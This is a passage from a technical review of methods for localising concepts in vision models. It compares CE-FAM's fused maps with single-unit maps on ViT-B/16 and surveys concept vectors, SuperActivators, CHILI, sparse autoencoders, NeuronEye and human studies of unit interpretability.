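$$\text{hit rate} = c \times h,$$

where c is the share of samples whose concept has a matched unit and h is the share of those samples whose map has an NRA above 0.5. A low hit rate can come from either factor, and Kuroki and Yamasaki report neither.

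CLIP-Dissect gives each channel one label. ResNet18 has 512 channels in its last layer, so at least 488 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have no channel. ViT-B/16 has 768 channels, so at least 232 classes have none. These numbers rise whenever two channels share a label. ResNet50 has 2,048 channels in its last layer, which is enough for every class to have one.

CE-FAM's scores allow a rough estimate of c because they pair an average NRA with a hit rate when no concept is missing. On ImageNet-S with ResNet18, CE-FAM's average NRA is 0.492 and its hit rate is 0.531. WWW's matched maps on ViT-B/16 have an average NRA of 0.448. If their scores are spread similarly, somewhat under half of these maps should be hits. WWW's overall hit rate of 0.038 would then imply that only about 8% of the samples had a matched unit, and most of its misses on ViT-B/16 would be due to missing labels.

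CLIP-Dissect's main problem, by contrast, seems to be bad maps. Its average NRA on ViT-B/16 is 0.171. CE-FAM's average is that low for its colour and part maps on the ResNets, and between 4% and 11% of those maps are hits. If a similar share of CLIP-Dissect's maps are hits, its hit rate of 0.045 over all samples implies that at least two fifths of the samples had a matched unit.

The same reasoning explains WWW's lead for materials on ViT-B/16. A hit rate of 0.005 with an average NRA of 0.318 suggests that the average was computed from only about 3% of the material samples. These estimates depend on the assumption about spread and could be off by a factor of two or more. Scoring all three methods only on the concepts they all match would settle the question and need no new training.

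The omissions probably favour the baselines, because the concepts matched to a unit are likely to be the easier ones. Missing labels therefore don't easily explain CE-FAM's lead in NRA on ImageNet-S with ViT-B/16. CE-FAM's hit rate is about twenty times WWW's, but that ratio is much weaker evidence of the maps' quality.

### Other differences between the methods

CE-FAM adds up the activations of many units, but it also uses a trained translator, and its weights can change from image to image. CLIP-Dissect and WWW involve no training and choose the same unit for "fish" in every photograph. Any of these differences could help explain the gap in scores.

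Kuroki and Yamasaki's ablations (runs with one component changed or removed) show that the source of the concept knowledge matters. The ablations used ResNet50 and the easier version of the Broden test.

| Vision-language model | Similarity loss | Layers | NRA | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | yes | four | 0.361 | 0.247 |
| CLIP | no | four | 0.338 | 0.209 |
| CLIP | yes | last only | 0.348 | 0.234 |
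| SigLIP | yes | four | 0.388 | 0.295 |
| SigLIP | no | four | 0.383 | 0.283 |
| SigLIP | yes | last only | 0.374 | 0.274 |

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP raises the hit rate by about 0.05, more than the similarity loss or the extra layers do. CE-FAM combines units the same way in both cases, so the improvement comes from better targets for the translator. Even without the similarity loss, CE-FAM with CLIP has a slightly higher average hit rate than CLIP-Dissect (0.209 against 0.199). None of these runs varies the number of units in the sum or uses ViT-B/16.

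To isolate fusion, one could keep CE-FAM's weights and cut the sum short. For each image and concept, a researcher would rank the 768 channels by the absolute size of their weight times the channel's standard deviation across patches. The second factor is there because a channel with the same value at every patch can't change which patches are brightest. The map would then use only the top K channels,

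$$M_K(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top }K}\beta_k A_k(p)\Bigr), \qquad K = 1,\ 5,\ 20,\ 768.$$

With K = 1, this is a single-unit map, but the translator has chosen the unit and every concept is covered. CE-FAM's advantage would come from choosing units well if the hit rate of this map on ImageNet-S were already close to 0.78, and from fusion if the hit rate were close to 0.04 and rose steadily with K. If the rotation argument is right, the hit rate should rise steadily, because no residual channel contains much of any one concept.

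The cut would somewhat understate how well small values of K can perform, because the translator learned all the weights together. In the earlier example with weights of 1, 1 and −2, dropping the third channel leaves a map that is brightest on the angler's hand. A second run should therefore train a new translator for each K on the channels it keeps, much as Fong and Vedaldi learned new weights for each reduced set of channels. Including the best single channel for each concept, chosen with masks on separate images, would also show how good a fixed single-unit map can get on ViT-B/16 without errors from the labelling method.

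### The final layer and the choice of baselines

The ImageNet-S test may also have used an unfavourable layer for single units. The classifier doesn't use the final patch tokens, so they are left untrained, as Cheng (2025) points out. The map from a single residual channel at these tokens in ViT-B/16 might be noisy for this reason alone, though CE-FAM's translator can still combine these channels into something useful. In ResNet50, by contrast, training pushes the last layer's channels to separate the classes. Repeating the test one or two blocks earlier would show how much of the gap depends on the layer. Kuroki and Yamasaki don't state which blocks they used for Broden.

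The labels could also come from the wrong token. CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's method, reduces each unit to one number per image. In a vision transformer, that number could come from the CLS token or from the patch tokens, and Kuroki and Yamasaki don't say which the baselines used. If it came from the CLS token, CLIP-Dissect labelled each channel by its value at a token that belongs to no patch, while the map showed the channel's values at the patches. This mismatch could explain why CLIP-Dissect's maps do so badly even when a label exists.

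The ImageNet-S comparison also lacks an obvious baseline. The dataset's concepts are the classifier's own classes, so the gradient of the class score can produce a map without CLIP or a translator. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) tested such maps on ViT-B/16. Their method, BiCAM, combines attention weights, value vectors and class gradients from the last eight layers. It had an IoU of 0.54 on ImageNet, compared with 0.52 for an earlier gradient method and 0.36 for attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers and ignores the class.

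These figures can't be compared with NRA, and they are less impressive than they look. Su and Luo's precision, recall and pixel accuracy imply that the annotated regions fill about half of the average image, so a map that marked every pixel would also have an IoU of about 0.5. Scoring class-gradient maps by NRA on ImageNet-S would be more informative. If they came close to 0.67, the transformer results would show little that is specific to concepts. WWW could supply another baseline. Ahn and colleagues also build a class heat map as a weighted sum of important units, but Kuroki and Yamasaki compared CE-FAM only with WWW's single-unit maps.

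This objection applies less to Broden. It includes parts, colours and materials for which the classifier has no output, and a map that covers only the main object would score badly on photographs with several labelled objects. CE-FAM's lead on Broden, where it scores 0.385 for objects and single units score less than 0.02, is therefore better evidence that the fused maps follow the concept.

### One transformer so far

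Kuroki and Yamasaki tested one vision transformer with one kind of training, and they report no error bars or repeated training runs. They say the method is unproven outside the settings they tried. They also expect CLIP's embedding, which has only 512 numbers, and the choice of concepts to limit the method, since a very large list of concepts adds noise from irrelevant ones.

No independent replication of the ViT-B/16 comparison appears to have been published, but later work has run related tests with other baselines. *ConceptScope* (2025) scored maps from a sparse autoencoder on 2,000 images with masks, but compared them with attention maps from vision-language models, not with single units. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studied classifiers that predict from a list of concept scores. Its baseline map, Concept Attention, had a mean IoU of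 57% for ImageNet classes and 46% for the concepts used to predict them. CE-FAM also scores lower on Broden than on ImageNet-S, so whole classes seem easier to locate with other methods too.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues give a reason to expect noise even in fused maps in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025). They scored tokens by their dot product with a concept vector, which is a weighted sum of all channels. Even in the layers where the concepts stood out most, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens from images without it.

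The choice of transformer could also change the result substantially. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connected three image encoders to the same language model and measured how often the tokens that most activated a feature lay inside the box around the matching object. The share was 93% for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA (trained to predict the representations of hidden image regions) and 20% for CLIP. These are sparse autoencoder features, not residual channels, but the spread is wide enough that the numbers for one supervised ViT-B/16 may not carry over to other vision transformers.

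## Other ways to combine units: concept vectors, sparse autoencoders and groups of neurons

CE-FAM computes new fusion weights for every image. The simplest alternative is to fit one list of weights per concept and use it for all images. For residual channels, this list is a concept vector, v_c, and each patch's score is the dot product of its token with v_c.

### Fitting a concept vector

Goldberg and colleagues compared several ways to find v_c in CLIP ViT-L/14 and in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that also accepts images. They first centred and rescaled the tokens of each layer. A mean prototype is the average of all training tokens that lie on the concept. A linear separator is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained on equal numbers of tokens on and off the concept. Both need masks for the training images.

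Fisher's formula suggests that the separator should do better than the prototype. After centring, the prototype is proportional to μ, the list of mean differences, so it ignores any noise the channels share. For the earlier pair of units, with a noise correlation of 0.8 and mean differences of 1 and 0.5, the prototype's weights are proportional to (1, 0.5) and give a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.87, worse than the 1.00 of the first unit alone. The best weights, proportional to (0.6, −0.3), reach 1.12. Only the separator can learn the negative weight, because the prototype's weights always have the same signs as the mean differences.

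Goldberg and colleagues also tried finding directions without masks. They sorted all training tokens into 1,000 clusters by k-means, took the centre of each cluster as a candidate vector, and matched each concept to the cluster that best detected it. The table shows how well the raw score maps agreed with human-made masks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the marked area that is on the concept) and recall (the share of the concept that the map marks).

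| Photographs | Model | Mean prototype | Linear separator | k-means cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | CLIP | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| COCO | Llama | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | CLIP | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Pascal | Llama | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| OpenSurfaces | Llama | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The separator scores 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the prototype in every row. For a single mask, an F1 of 0.65 corresponds to an IoU of 0.48, and an F1 of 0.31 to an IoU of 0.18. Materials are harder to locate than objects, as they were for CE-FAM.

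### Only the highest scores reliably show that a concept is present

These maps are still noisy because, even in the best layers, most tokens that lie on a concept have scores that overlap with those of background tokens. In one COCO photograph, a dog is reflected in a car mirror. The maps for "animal" and "person" both highlight the reflection, although there are no people in the picture.

Goldberg and colleagues give the name SuperActivators to the few tokens with extremely high scores. A tail parameter δ sets the threshold for a concept:

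$$\tau_c = Q_{1-\delta}\bigl(\text{scores of tokens on the concept}\bigr),$$

where Q is a quantile, so only a fraction δ of the tokens on the concept score higher than τ_c. With δ = 10%, a fish that covers 40 patches would have about four SuperActivators on average.

Their detector counts a concept as present if any token in the image exceeds the threshold. For most concepts, this worked best with δ between 5% and 10%, and accuracy fell as more of the distribution passed the threshold. With a threshold tuned for each concept, the detector had an F1 of 0.83 on COCO for Llama's linear separators. The best alternative, asking the model in words whether the concept was present, had an F1 of 0.69. The 14-point gap is the largest for these separators on any dataset, compared with 11 points on Pascal and about 6 on OpenSurfaces. Setting δ to 10% for every concept still gave an F1 of 0.80 on COCO.

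The detection rule partly explains this preference for a small tail, because one false alarm is enough to get an image wrong. If 1% of the tokens in images without fish exceed the threshold, an image with 256 patches has two or three false alarms on average, so the detector will often report a fish that isn't there. The same error rate matters less for a map that outlines a fish, since two or three stray patches hardly change the IoU when the fish covers 60 patches. SuperActivators make poor outlines, however. If only four patches pass the threshold, all on a fish that covers 40, the IoU is 0.10.

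The few brightest patches of a "fish" heat map are therefore good evidence that the photograph contains a fish, provided the software doesn't scale each map to its own maximum. Middling scores are weak evidence that there is a fish, though they can help outline one that is known to be there. A dark patch doesn't rule out a fish, because many tokens on a concept score no higher than the background.

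### How attention could produce the tail

Goldberg and colleagues trace the tail to attention heads that favour a concept in two ways. In such a head, tokens with high concept scores attend mostly to other tokens with high scores, and the head adds more of the concept's direction to them. If γ is the strength of the first effect and λ the strength of the second, and the rest of the network adds nothing, the score of patch i becomes

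$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}.$$

They prove that every gap between two scores grows under this rule. The growth is fastest at the top when the scores, weighted by attention, have a long upper tail. An image with 100 patches and γ = λ = 1 illustrates this:

| | 90 background patches | 9 ordinary fish patches | 1 strong fish patch |
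|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After one round | 0.11 | 1.32 | 2.83 |
| After two rounds | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.41 |
| After three rounds | 1.37 | 7.71 | 10.82 |

In the first two rounds, the strong patch's score rises from 2.0 to 2.3 times that of the ordinary fish patches. In the third, the ratio drops to 1.4, because by then both kinds of fish patch attend almost entirely to the strong one and both scores rise by about 5.4. Goldberg and colleagues call the first phase tail amplification and the second equalization. They argue that SuperActivators appear because real networks have a limited number of layers and because noise delays equalization.

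The assumption about attention heads has some support. Goldberg and colleagues found at least one such head for every concept in every model they tested, with a median of six per concept, mostly in the early and middle layers. They removed heads one after another, starting with those most aligned with the concept, and measured the gap between the top 5% of scores and the middle of the distribution. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, the gap shrank more than when they removed heads in random order. However, the theory assumes an initial upper tail and doesn't explain why a few fish patches start with higher scores than the others.

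### Weights taken from the image itself

Goldberg and colleagues also use SuperActivators to make a concept vector specific to an image, replacing v_c with the average of the SuperActivators in that image. They tested this local vector mainly as a target for attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the tokens' similarity to the target. LIME, for example, perturbs the image many times and fits a linear model to the effects. The table gives F1 scores for concepts whose original vectors were linear separators.

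| Photographs | Model | Raw map, local vector | LIME, separator | LIME, local vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CLIP | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| COCO | Llama | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pascal | CLIP | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pascal | Llama | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenSurfaces | CLIP | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| OpenSurfaces | Llama | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The local vector improves LIME's results in every row. Over six image and text datasets, it matched or raised F1 in 96% of the combinations of attribution method, model and type of concept vector. It also improved insertion and deletion scores, which measure how similarity to the target changes as one adds or removes the highest-ranked parts of the input. These scores depend on the target as well as the map, so F1 is the clearer comparison.

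For raw maps, however, the local vector is worse than the fixed separator in all six cases, by 0.06 to 0.15, so varying the weights by image is not an advantage in itself. The local vector averages a few tokens, so it probably includes whatever else those tokens have in common, such as the water around the fish. The separator was trained to ignore such content.

Neither kind of map is always better. On COCO, the separator's raw map beats LIME with the local vector by 0.15 F1 for Llama and 0.23 for CLIP. On OpenSurfaces, LIME has roughly twice the raw map's F1 for Llama. The raw map shows which tokens contain the concept, while LIME's attribution map shows which parts of the picture cause them to contain it.

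### Groups of CLIP neurons

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) combines MLP hidden neurons rather than the residual channels used in the vectors above. It chooses the neurons by their effect on CLIP's output.

That effect is hard to isolate. The part of a neuron's contribution that goes straight to the output hardly varies between images, and if one removes the neuron, other parts of the network compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure the route through later attention layers. An active neuron n adds a multiple of a fixed vector w_n to a token, and later heads carry some of this to the CLS token. Apart from some rescaling steps, this second-order effect is

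$$\phi_n = \sum_h \Bigl(\sum_p \alpha_h(p)\,A_n(p)\Bigr)\,P\,W_h\,w_n,$$

where h runs over all heads in later layers, α_h(p) is the attention weight from the CLS token to position p, W_h is the head's fixed matrix, and P projects the result into the space CLIP shares between images and texts.

Only the sum in brackets depends on the image, so the effect is always a mixture of the same vectors, one per head. In practice, a single direction r_n is nearly enough for classification. In layer 9 of ViT-B/32, a 12-layer CLIP model, this direction explained only 48% of the variance in a neuron's effect. But when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every neuron's effect in a layer with its one-dimensional approximation, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

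Each neuron also mattered for only a small share of the images. Gandelsman and colleagues could replace a neuron's effect with its average on more than 98% of the images without much loss of accuracy, as long as the images with the largest effects kept their own values. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 2% of images accounted for only 10% of a channel's total effect. The results may differ because the studies used different networks, or because they measured effects differently. Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of all changes in accuracy and loss, so thousands of tiny changes to the loss could make up most of their total without altering any predicted label.

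Since r_n lies in CLIP's shared space, it can be approximated by a weighted sum of text embeddings. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the texts from a large pool with a standard algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit. With 128 texts per neuron, CLIP's accuracy came close to its original level. The texts show that the neurons are polysemantic. For example, the strongest words for one neuron in layer 9 include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". Gandelsman and colleagues exploited such overlaps by adding objects that share neurons with "deer" to generated pictures of dogs, which led CLIP to misclassify about 23% of the pictures as deer. A similar attack based on removing neurons succeeded about 6% of the time.

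To locate a fish, they rank the neurons in layers 8 to 10 by the absolute value of the dot product between r_n and the text embedding for "fish". They then average the activation maps of the top 200:

$$M(p) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{top }200} A_n(p).$$

This is fusion with equal weights for about 2% of the neurons in those layers and zero weight for the rest. They rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and mark everything above 0.5 as fish. The table compares the results on ImageNet photographs with masks for the main object. The final column, mean average precision (mAP), measures how well the map ranks pixels, regardless of the threshold.

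| Method | Pixel accuracy (%) | Mean IoU (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| TextSpan | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Attention weights | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 |

TextSpan, an earlier method by the same researchers, adds up, for each image patch, what each attention head contributes to CLIP's score for the text. The 200 neurons improve on it only slightly, though Gandelsman and colleagues note that the neurons' maps cover more of each object, while TextSpan tends to highlight the most distinctive parts.

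The weights are crude, which makes the result more impressive. Ranking by absolute value includes neurons that push CLIP's output away from "fish", and the average gives them the same positive weight as the others. If one of them responds to water, the averaged map will be brighter over the water. Signed weights could subtract that neuron's activation instead. The test is fairly easy, though, because each picture has one labelled foreground. A map of whatever stands out would score well even if it didn't depend on the word "fish". The comparison also leaves out the best single neuron, so we can't tell from it how much the averaging contributes.

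### Separating an object from its context

TextSpan is a form of fusion too, with attention heads in place of neurons. If E_text is the embedding of the text, the contribution of head h at patch p is

$$A_h(p) = \alpha_h(p)\,\bigl(g_h \cdot z(p)\bigr), \qquad g_h = (P\,W_h)^{\top} E_{\text{text}},$$

again apart from rescaling. Each head thus has its own concept vector g_h, and its map is dimmer wherever the CLS token pays little attention. TextSpan adds the maps of all heads with equal weight.

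*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* calls this sum Concept Attention and points out that the CLIP score it decomposes can be high even when the context merely suggests the concept. On photographs of birds, CLIP's average score for a body part was 15.58 when the part was visible and 15.61 when it wasn't. Framing may explain some of this, since the photographs with a missing part are more often close-ups. But the same problem could affect any method that learns from CLIP's description of a whole image, including CE-FAM.

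The proposed remedy is CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It first smooths each head's map with a median filter, which removes isolated spikes from high-norm tokens. It then gives each head a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well its maps overlap with masks in a set of training images:

$$w_h = \mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{IoU}}\bigr],$$

where a is a constant. The object map is the sum of w_h times each smoothed map, and the context map is the sum of 1 − w_h times each. A head with a weight of 0.8 therefore contributes 80% of its map to the object and 20% to the context at every patch, whether or not that patch is on the fish. CHILI separates heads that tend to follow objects from heads that don't, and a head that responds to the fish and the water alike will put both in both maps. The weights are also the same for every concept, so only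 the text embedding makes a map specific to "fish".

For ImageNet classes, CHILI had a mean IoU of 60.2% and a pixel accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 57.1% and 76.8% for Concept Attention. For parts such as heads, tails and paws, its mean IoU was 47.7%, compared with 46.2%. These gains are small given that CHILI uses masks and Concept Attention doesn't need them.

The object score does less well at detecting whether a part is visible. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the part scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. CHILI raised it from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on the bird photographs. Most of the confusion between a part and its usual context evidently remains. Replacing CLIP's full scores with the object scores lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 73.6% to 72.8%, perhaps because the context had been helping it.

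### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs neither masks nor texts to find its directions, because it learns them by rebuilding the tokens. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronEye*, use the TopK version, which keeps only the k highest activations at each patch:

$$h(p) = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,z(p))\bigr), \qquad \hat z(p) = W_{\text{dec}}\,h(p).$$

W_enc has many more rows than the token has channels, and h(p) has one entry for each row, called an SAE feature. Training minimises the squared difference between z(p) and ẑ(p), plus a small penalty on the size of the active entries.

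Let e_j be row j of W_enc. Before the selection, the value of feature j is e_j · z(p), a weighted sum of residual channels with the same weights for every image. An SAE feature is therefore a concept vector that nobody chose in advance, followed by a selection. The feature adds to the rebuilt token along a direction d_j, which is a column of W_dec and can differ from e_j. This helps because the best direction for reading a feature isn't always the direction in which the network stores it.

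SAE maps look clean because only the k strongest features are kept at each patch. Suppose k is 2 and the weighted sums at a patch on the fish's tail are 0.9 for "water", 0.7 for "scales", 0.4 for "fish" and −0.2 for "boat". Only "water" and "scales" are kept, so the "fish" map is blank there. The selection also removes a false alarm, such as a response of 0.1 to "fish" at a patch of sky, when two other features are stronger. A fixed threshold would remove weak responses too, but here the cut-off depends on what else the patch contains. An SAE map can therefore have a gap where the response to the fish was quite strong, because other features were stronger.

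Goldberg and colleagues found that concept detection with SAE features was competitive with other concept vectors but varied little with δ. They suggest that training for sparsity already isolates the tail.

Localisation tests mostly concern this tail. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* counted only how many of a feature's most active tokens fell inside the matching object's box. A feature that responded only to the eyes of fish would score 100%, because the test doesn't measure how much of the object the feature covers. A box also includes background, so tokens there count as hits. *ConceptScope* used masks, which are stricter, but its baselines were attention maps. Neither test shows whether an SAE feature outlines a fish better than a linear separator or a single residual channel.

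### Grouping features by question

A large dictionary can split one concept over several features, for instance one for fins and one for scales. Fusing features then becomes useful again. NeuronEye, a method by Yan and colleagues, does this inside two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. It works on the image's patch tokens in a layer that also processes the words of the question.

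They discard features that are active in too few images and have Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that accepts images, give each remaining feature a short label based on the patches that activate it most. They then sort the features into 64 groups with similar labels. When someone asks a question, a small trained network picks the relevant groups. The map of group c adds up its features:

$$M_c(p) = \sum_{j\,\in\,c} h_j(p) = \Bigl(\sum_{j\,\in\,c,\ \text{active at }p} e_j\Bigr)\cdot z(p).$$

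Selecting only the active features lets the fusion weights change from patch to patch. Otherwise, the sum in brackets would be the same at every patch, and the group would be equivalent to a single concept vector. Varying the weights could help with concepts that lie on a curved surface. For example, if one feature responds to fish facing left and another to fish facing right, the group can cover both, even where their average would be close to zero.

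NeuronEye feeds the features from the highest-scoring patches back into the model, and at a later layer it weakens the directions that dominate the patch tokens. On CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.6%, with most of the gain on questions about distance (76.2% to 85.7%). LLaVA improved from 64.3% to 65.7% overall but lost 8.3 points on counting. On medical images, Qwen's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to the dictionary having been learned from everyday photographs.

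As a control, they also tried random groups. Without the later weakening step, Qwen scored 80.9% with the meaningful groups and 78.6% with random ones, so the grouping matters. This is at best indirect evidence about the maps, because the benchmarks score answers, not outlines. The evidence on location consists of examples, such as a map that highlights people and their clothes for a question about whether all the players are wearing black shirts.

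### The methods side by side

The methods differ most in where the weights come from and in how researchers tested the maps.

| Method | Source of the weights | Labels needed | Do the weights vary by image? | Tests of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prototype | Average of tokens on the concept | Masks | No | F1 against masks |
| Linear separator | Classifier for tokens on and off the concept | Masks | No | F1 against masks |
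| Local SuperActivators | Average of the image's highest-scoring tokens | Masks, to fit the original vector | Yes | F1 against masks, insertion and deletion |
| 200 CLIP neurons | Match between a neuron's effect and a text | None beyond CLIP's own training | No | Masks of the main object |
| CHILI | Text match, attention and each head's overlap with masks | Masks | Only through attention | Masks of classes and parts |
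| SAE feature | Rebuilding the tokens | None, except to name the feature | No, but the selection varies by patch | Boxes, and masks with attention maps as the baseline |
| NeuronEye | Groups of SAE features | Labels written by a language model | Yes, through the question and the selection | Examples, accuracy of answers |
| CE-FAM | Gradient of a network trained to imitate CLIP | None beyond CLIP's own training | Yes | Masks, with single-unit maps as the baseline |

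Of the methods in the table, only CE-FAM has been compared directly with single-unit maps on a vision transformer. That comparison would be easiest to add for the linear separators. A researcher could use the same training masks to choose the best single residual channel for each concept, with its own threshold and sign, and score it by F1 on the same test images. Unlike CE-FAM's comparison, this one would involve no labels from CLIP and no missing concepts, so any difference in F1 between the separator and the single channel would come from combining channels.

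## Human ratings of single units and SAE features

Segmentation masks can only test maps of things that somebody has outlined. A unit that responded just as consistently to something nobody outlines, such as the gap between two objects, would score badly against any set of masks. Several groups have therefore shown people the images that activate a unit most and asked whether they see a common pattern.

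### Ratings in every layer of a vision transformer

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2. They compared SAE features with "raw neurons", which are presumably residual channels, since the autoencoders take the residual stream as input.

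For each layer, Kim and colleagues drew 640 visualisations at random from a mix of features and neurons. Raters judged whether each one was interpretable without knowing if it showed a feature or a neuron. They answered "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) and added a brief explanation. Kim and colleagues rated the visualisations themselves and also recruited 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no specialised knowledge of the field, who each spent about two hours on the task.

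Both groups rated SAE features significantly higher than neurons in every layer. The layer averages appear only in a plot, so the gap is hard to measure exactly. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because its standard error in any one layer is at most 0.04 if half of the 640 visualisations were of each kind. The students' ratings are more convincing, because an expert might recognise an SAE feature from its display even in a blind test, since a feature is zero at most patches and a residual channel almost never is.

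Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. Kim and colleagues found that features in the middle layers often represented abstract concepts that took a lot of effort to identify, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. A three-point scale can't distinguish a feature with no pattern from one whose pattern the rater missed, so the lower middle-layer scores may partly reflect how hard the features are to describe.

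Next, they annotated 200 features per layer in all three models, about 6,600 in total, and cross-checked each other's interpretations. Colours and lines were common in early layers and objects in later ones, much as Dorszewski and colleagues found with automatic labels. The annotators also found kinds of feature that CLIP-Dissect would probably miss because it averages over positions, such as early features that respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the picture shows. The annotation scheme also had categories for "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable" features, so an SAE feature may not have a single meaning.

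These transformers have 12 blocks, but the total of 6,600 works out to 11 layers per model, and Kim and colleagues call layer 10, counting from 0, the final layer. They therefore seem to have left out the patch tokens after the last block. Kuroki and Yamasaki took their single-unit maps on ImageNet-S from those tokens, so the ratings don't measure how coherent the channels in those maps are.

### What the raters saw

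The usual display for a unit is a row of the images that activate it most. This works poorly in early layers, where a feature often responds to only a few patches in an image, and sometimes to just one, which is about 0.5% of the picture. If a feature responds to a horizontal edge, its top images might show a boat, a bookshelf and a beach, and a rater who sees only whole photographs would reasonably answer "no".

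Kim and colleagues therefore added the most active patches to the display, and early features that had seemed meaningless turned out to be consistent. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner sits inside a single patch. By the sixth layer, a feature picks out the foreheads of many different animals, which requires context from other patches.

The display also included class labels and a "logit lens", which shows the classes that a feature's direction points towards. According to Kim and colleagues, adding the patch and the class significantly improved interpretability, but they don't report ratings of the same features with and without them. A class label can also give raters the answer, while a patch only shows them where to look. For example, a rater who sees ten photographs labelled "tench" may answer "yes" without knowing whether the feature responds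 to scales, water or hands.

The rating therefore depends on both the feature and how it is displayed. Features and neurons were displayed the same way, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but whole images might have narrowed the gap if patches raise the ratings of features more than those of neurons. A small experiment could settle this by showing the same features and neurons as patches to some raters and as whole images to others.

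### An older test with a right answer

Yes-or-no ratings depend on what each rater is willing to call interpretable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, instead used a task with a right answer. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

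The study covered nine models, including a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B. In the transformers, the units came only from the MLP blocks. The study tested about 84 units per model, and 30 people saw each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials. Larger models and larger training sets did not improve accuracy, and the two newest architectures, ViT and ConvNeXt, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014.

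Accuracy fell sharply when the task became harder. For ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but drew the new ones from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Images at that level still activate the unit more than 99% of images do. The drop fits Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a unit's top images account for little of its effect. It is also a problem for mapping a unit on an ordinary photograph, where most activations are weaker still.

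### How well the 2023 results have held up

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of image similarity. For a new image q, let Δ(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice between the right image q⁺ and the wrong one q⁻ is

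$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr),$$

where σ is the same squeezing function as in Net2Vec and α is a constant. Averaged over 20 trials per unit, this score correlated at 0.80 with the human results for single units and at 0.98 for whole models. Over 835 models and more than 70 million units, models that classified ImageNet more accurately had less interpretable units on average (a correlation of −0.54).

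That agrees with the 2023 conclusion about scale, but the formula also shows a weakness in the task. The score rises if q⁻ closely resembles the weakly activating images, even when q⁺ resembles nothing in particular. People can use the same shortcut. If the weakly activating images all show corn, they can rule out the picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. An untrained ResNet-50 also scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour.

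Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut helps. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32 puts the transformer ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

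This reversal depends on the choice of correction. If scores are instead measured as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the two networks are almost equal, at 57% for the transformer and 58% for ResNet-50. We can therefore conclude little from the small differences between architectures in the 2023 study. The study's finding that people understand a unit's strongest responses much better than its slightly weaker ones doesn't depend on comparing architectures.

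### Single channels against combinations

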